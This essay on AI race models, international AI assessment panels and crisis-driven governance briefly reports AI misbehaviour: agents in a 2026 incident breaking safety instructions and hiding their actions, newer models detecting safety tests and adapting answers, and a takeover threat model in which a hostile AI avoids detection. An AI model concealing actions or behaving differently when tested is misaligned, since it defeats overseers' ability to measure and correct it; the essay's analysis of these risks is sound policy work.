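*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 causes a disaster 30 percent of the time. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity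 of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as the team's own success.

With a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
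| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones. The leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (an enmity of 1) chooses a safety of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the enmity and on how much capability matters.

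In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number called decisiveness sets how reliably the leading state wins. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 73 percent of the time if decisiveness is 2, and 99 percent if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race.

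When luck helps decide who wins an AI race, public knowledge of states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, meaning that even a small lead matters a lot. In the model's plotted case, private knowledge becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. Whether publishing capabilities would calm an AI race therefore depends partly on how much a small lead matters, which nobody knows.

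They illustrate this with the Cold War. After the public launch of Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind and sped up its own satellite programme. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted but kept its real numbers secret, and the American air force believed the United States was far behind. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Four examples chosen to fit a model can't confirm it, but the missile example shows that secrecy can also cause a race. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Reliable evidence that a rival is far behind may be one of the better reasons to slow down.

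In both models the competitors already know how dangerous it is to cut corners, so neither covers a warning that reveals new danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models such a warning. A laboratory publishes proof that AI has a dangerous capability, and its rival wonders whether the laboratory has also pulled ahead. Suppose that by speeding up, the rival would gain 10 if the laboratory is ahead and 2 if it isn't, and would lose 3 either way. It speeds up if it puts the chance that the laboratory is ahead above 12.5 percent. If the confirmed danger raises the loss from 3 to 5, that threshold rises to 37.5 percent. So the warning gives the rival a reason for caution, but it may also convince the rival that it is behind.

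Some evidence suggests that companies react this way. Ding notes that OpenAI started a project on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious software flaws, OpenAI widened access to its cybersecurity programme. But the programme had existed since February, and public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

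In Ding's analysis, a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the total risk if its only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. It would stay silent if a warning raised that risk. Subsidies for warnings can undo this benefit by prompting more warnings and making the rival more likely to react to each one. Adding a confidential channel reduces the rival's reaction to each public warning. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing may not have that effect, since it would send the news straight to the rival.

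### The panels that advise governments

Two international groups assess AI for governments, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. The one he leads writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominate the report's advisers, but Bengio and the other writers decide its content. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) describes a February 2026 panel discussion of what had changed since the first edition, in which Bengio pointed to AI agents that work for long periods, use the internet and login details, and interact with one another.

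The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the other group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In a press release on its July report, the panel warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence before regulating AI may miss their chance to prevent harm (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). According to the journalist Le Poidevin, the panel also reported that the complexity of tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to do tasks three to eight times as complex after a year.

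The panel can also publish short briefs between reports, and its first, in September, was about the Hugging Face break-in. The UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two readings of the incident. The immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A government that accepts only the first reading would want better-sealed test environments, but accepting the second gives it a reason to question how companies train their most advanced systems. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

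Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which slows the IPCC down but makes its findings harder for them to disown. The UN's AI panel doesn't need approval from governments or any UN body for its findings, so its members can write quickly and bluntly, but governments can ignore the findings more easily. When the panel was being negotiated, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding it, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, also warns that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

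The ozone panels report to governments that already have a treaty and can vote to tighten its limits. They also tell them which substitutes exist and how well they work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no treaty to inform, and its mandate excludes military AI, which rival states may care about most. It must also be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

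### Whose data, and whose test?

British scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's records, and parents in St. Louis could send their children's teeth to a laboratory. AI researchers are less able to gather evidence independently. Wilkinson and colleagues write that regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate the most advanced models themselves, and rely on what developers report or agree to show them. The UN panel is not fully separate from industry either, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

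A rival government has little reason to trust what AI companies disclose, even when it embarrasses them, or the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs itself. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the White House has also decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Chinese officials therefore can't judge whether an American finding of danger or safety rests on a good test.

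Safety tests are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect these tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety*. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations, but recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave only 2 percent of the time. A government could conclude that the danger was a fifth of its true size, and more tests of the same kind would make it more confident in that wrong estimate.

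A model that detects a test can look better than it is, or worse if it acts recklessly because the consequences aren't real. Sceptics can cite either possibility to discount laboratory evidence. Records of ordinary use would help, but these too belong to the companies.

### Waiting for a warning shot

If laboratory evidence is this easy to doubt, governments may not act until something goes badly wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026, four months before the break-ins became public, that rapid progress on international AI rules may be possible only after a crisis. In normal times, the United States and China both put national advantage first. A crisis makes inaction more damaging, leaves less time for objections and concentrates authority in a few officials and experts.

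Wilkinson and colleagues' best example of a crisis that led to international rules is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. The crisis hit all the large economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks already had the power to respond. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. It led to reforms in Britain but few international rules, because no international body was responsible for dealing with such attacks. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for an AI crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on unacceptable risks and giving AI safety institutes emergency powers.

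The claim that international rules rarely come from foresight alone fits Chernobyl better than ozone or climate. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the climate convention in 1992 largely because of forecasts. But both were framework conventions that required little of their members, so states might still need a crisis before they accept a demanding limit on AI.

The main objection is that the first unmistakable warning could come too late. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a hostile AI far more capable than people would not make a mistake clumsy enough to let them stop it in time. Any disaster people survived would therefore probably involve a weaker system, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that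 the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. The page also notes that COVID-19 did not end research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though some scientists suspected that the virus had leaked from a laboratory.

The argument that no survivable warning will come depends on AI systems going from clumsy to unstoppable with little in between. The 2026 incidents are some evidence against that, because capable agents misbehaved, people caught them, and the damage was limited. But people can get used to such incidents, and the governments' response gives some reason to worry that they will. A misread warning can also lead to restraint, as when mad cow disease may have turned Europeans against genetically modified crops, though nobody should count on such luck.

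Waiting also makes a later agreement harder. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to spread and supply chains to become less concentrated, which would make compliance harder to check. They estimate that if the United States paused alone today, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" when the UN panel's report appeared in July (United Nations, 2026).

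Governments can prepare for a crisis without relying on one to come in time. When the proof against CFCs arrived in March 1988, the ozone treaty already included scheduled reviews and a way to tighten its limits. An AI agreement with weak limits and good inspections could prepare governments in the same way, though its members would still have to agree on what evidence would lead them to tighten the limits.
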